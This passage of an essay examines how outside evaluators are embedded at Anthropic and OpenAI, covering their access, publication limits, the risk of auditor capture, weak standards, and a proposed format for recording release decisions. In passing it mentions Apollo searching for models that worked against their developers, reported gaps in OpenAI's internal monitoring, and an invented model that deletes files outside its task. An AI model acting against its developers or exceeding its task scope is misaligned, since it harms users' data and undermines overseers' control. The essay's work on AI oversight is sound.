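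Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. This may matter more than the computers, because evaluators who hear about a disagreement in conversation know which documents to ask for.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave.

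Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators. METR is in the top tier and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information than METR. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give assessors employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

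Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with selected alignment tests, records of past training and safety case documents. OpenAI approves each member of the team. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

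Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will look for signs that models have worked against their developers, and judge whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly write for OpenAI's own researchers.

The restrictions on conversation are the most worrying. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors especially need to meet employees whose warnings managers have dismissed, but those employees are probably the least likely to want OpenAI to know. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also told NPR that no assessor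 could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks OpenAI chose good assessors for worthwhile projects, but that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which he considers most important.

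| Arrangement | Who picks the checkers | What they can see | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, which also employs or hires them | In principle, everything | The whole report, which goes to the board |
| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for a narrow investigation | The whole report, since SecureBio needs approval to publish |
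| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Details in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential details, and some of what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Non-public details, and all results about internal-only models |

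OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But without a deadline, a company could launch a model before anyone outside learned what was wrong with it.

None of these assessors is known to have the power to stop a release. They can at most publish their findings or warn a board that has that power.

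### Capture

The company picks every assessor in the table, which is a reason to doubt them. Assessors who are too harsh may not be invited back, and others may become too friendly with the company without noticing.

Financial ties threaten the independence of some outside assessors more than others. Transluce is accepting computing, equipment and desks from OpenAI for its pilot, but no other payment. METR, a nonprofit, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. Goodfire looks less independent. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

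Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture raises a similar doubt. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has a reason to want its clients to feel confident about the models.

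A clean audit report is less reassuring if the auditor may be captured by the company. To illustrate, suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's safeguards have a serious fault. An independent auditor would find and report the fault 80% of the time, a captured one would never report it, and neither would report a fault that wasn't there. A clean report from an auditor who is certainly independent lowers the chance of a fault to about 8%. If there is a 25% chance that the auditor is captured, a clean report lowers it only to about 15%.

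Depending on a company for access doesn't make an assessor's critical report less convincing, because a captured auditor wouldn't have written it. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. So dependent assessors will sometimes publish bad news about a company. But the public got only a summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the two organisations had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

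Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Internal auditors are harder to protect, since the company they criticise pays their salaries. Boeing's authorised employees were in a similar position, and many reported pressure.

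### Weak standards

An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own rule can honestly pass the company even if the rule is bad. Grok 4 Fast scored just under xAI's limit on dishonesty, so an auditor checking only that limit would have had to pass it. The same auditor would have failed Grok Code Fast 1, which was far over the limit, so even a poor standard would have been of some use.

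*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027, a month later, to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

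Even when a safety standard is vague, an auditor can still help by asking the company what it means before a launch. OpenAI and its critics argued over the wording of the Preparedness Framework after GPT-5.3-Codex was on sale. An auditor could have asked OpenAI to commit to one reading earlier, when the answer could still have affected the launch.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, proposing that auditors choose their own criteria and judge companies against the industry's best practices as well as the companies' own policies. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without a body like this, audits may mostly reassure people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than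 people".

### What an audit can't observe

No auditor can watch the world in which the company released the model anyway. This objection is correct, and better access won't remove it.

Auditors could still check the company's account of a hold against the four documents. They could also test the withheld model and judge independently how dangerous it was. Their findings wouldn't prove that releasing the model would have caused harm, but they would be much better evidence than a company's description of a model nobody else has seen.

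OpenAI's current terms make it hard for outsiders to check its safety team's work publicly. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and a model that OpenAI cancels before release stays internal. On a plain reading, Transluce could confirm to the Safety and Security Committee that a cancelled model was dangerous but couldn't tell anyone else. The rule is meant to protect trade secrets, but it would also keep the public from seeing the best evidence that OpenAI's safety team had done its job.

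OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI says it will include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. This round may be more useful than the first, because no other assessment in the scheme bears as directly on whether safety staff change what the company does.

### A decision record

Assessors could answer that question more easily if companies recorded their decisions in a standard form. A minimal record would have one entry for each planned release, large training run or internal deployment. Staff would open the entry when managers set a date, before anyone knew whether there was a problem. If a company started entries only after finding a fault, it could leave out cases it didn't want on record, and nobody would know the total number of decisions.

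Here is an invented entry for an invented model.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | 2 March 2027. The head of product schedules Model K for all customers on 6 April. |
| Finding | 19 March. An internal tester reports that K deleted files outside its task in 14 of 400 test runs. The previous model did so in 2 of 400. |
| Recommendation | 22 March. The safety team asks for a six-week delay to retrain the model. |
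| Decision and reasons | 24 March. The chief executive allows two weeks and adds a prompt asking users to confirm each deletion. In a repeat of the 14 failed runs, the prompt stopped 12 deletions. |
| Dissent | 24 March. The safety lead objects that nobody has tried the prompt on tasks lasting several hours. |
| Cost | The finance team estimates $90 million in lost sales. |
| Follow-up | 20 October. K has been on sale for six months. Customers have reported 31 unwanted deletions, 27 of them during long tasks. |

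This entry counts as both a hold and an override. The company delayed and changed the model for safety reasons, but gave the safety team a third of the time it wanted. A press release would probably mention only the delay. The chief executive's reasoning was defensible, since the prompt seemed to bring K back to the previous model's level. The follow-up suggests the safety lead was right about long tasks, though it can't show whether six weeks of retraining would have fixed the problem.

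Each part of the entry needs a date, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards. The company could send a copy to its board and its outside assessor on the same day, then publish the entry a year later with dangerous details removed. In the meantime it could publish totals, for example 12 decisions, including three holds and two overrides, with one decision counted as both a hold and an override. The secretive company in the earlier example, which stopped nine dangerous models out of ten and told nobody, would then get credit for stopping them.

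A low number of overrides could still be misleading. Safety staff who expect to lose may ask only for what they think executives will accept, and the record will then show perfect agreement. Readers may notice this from the tester's finding and the dissent, if people feel free to write them honestly.

Companies could also leave warnings out, so an assessor would have to compare the record with other evidence. If a company omitted one warning in ten, an assessor who checked the record for 20 warnings picked at random from emails, messages and interviews would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^20). The assessor would need to read internal messages and talk to staff the company hadn't chosen. METR's terms at Anthropic may well allow that, but OpenAI's assessors couldn't do it under the terms announced in November.
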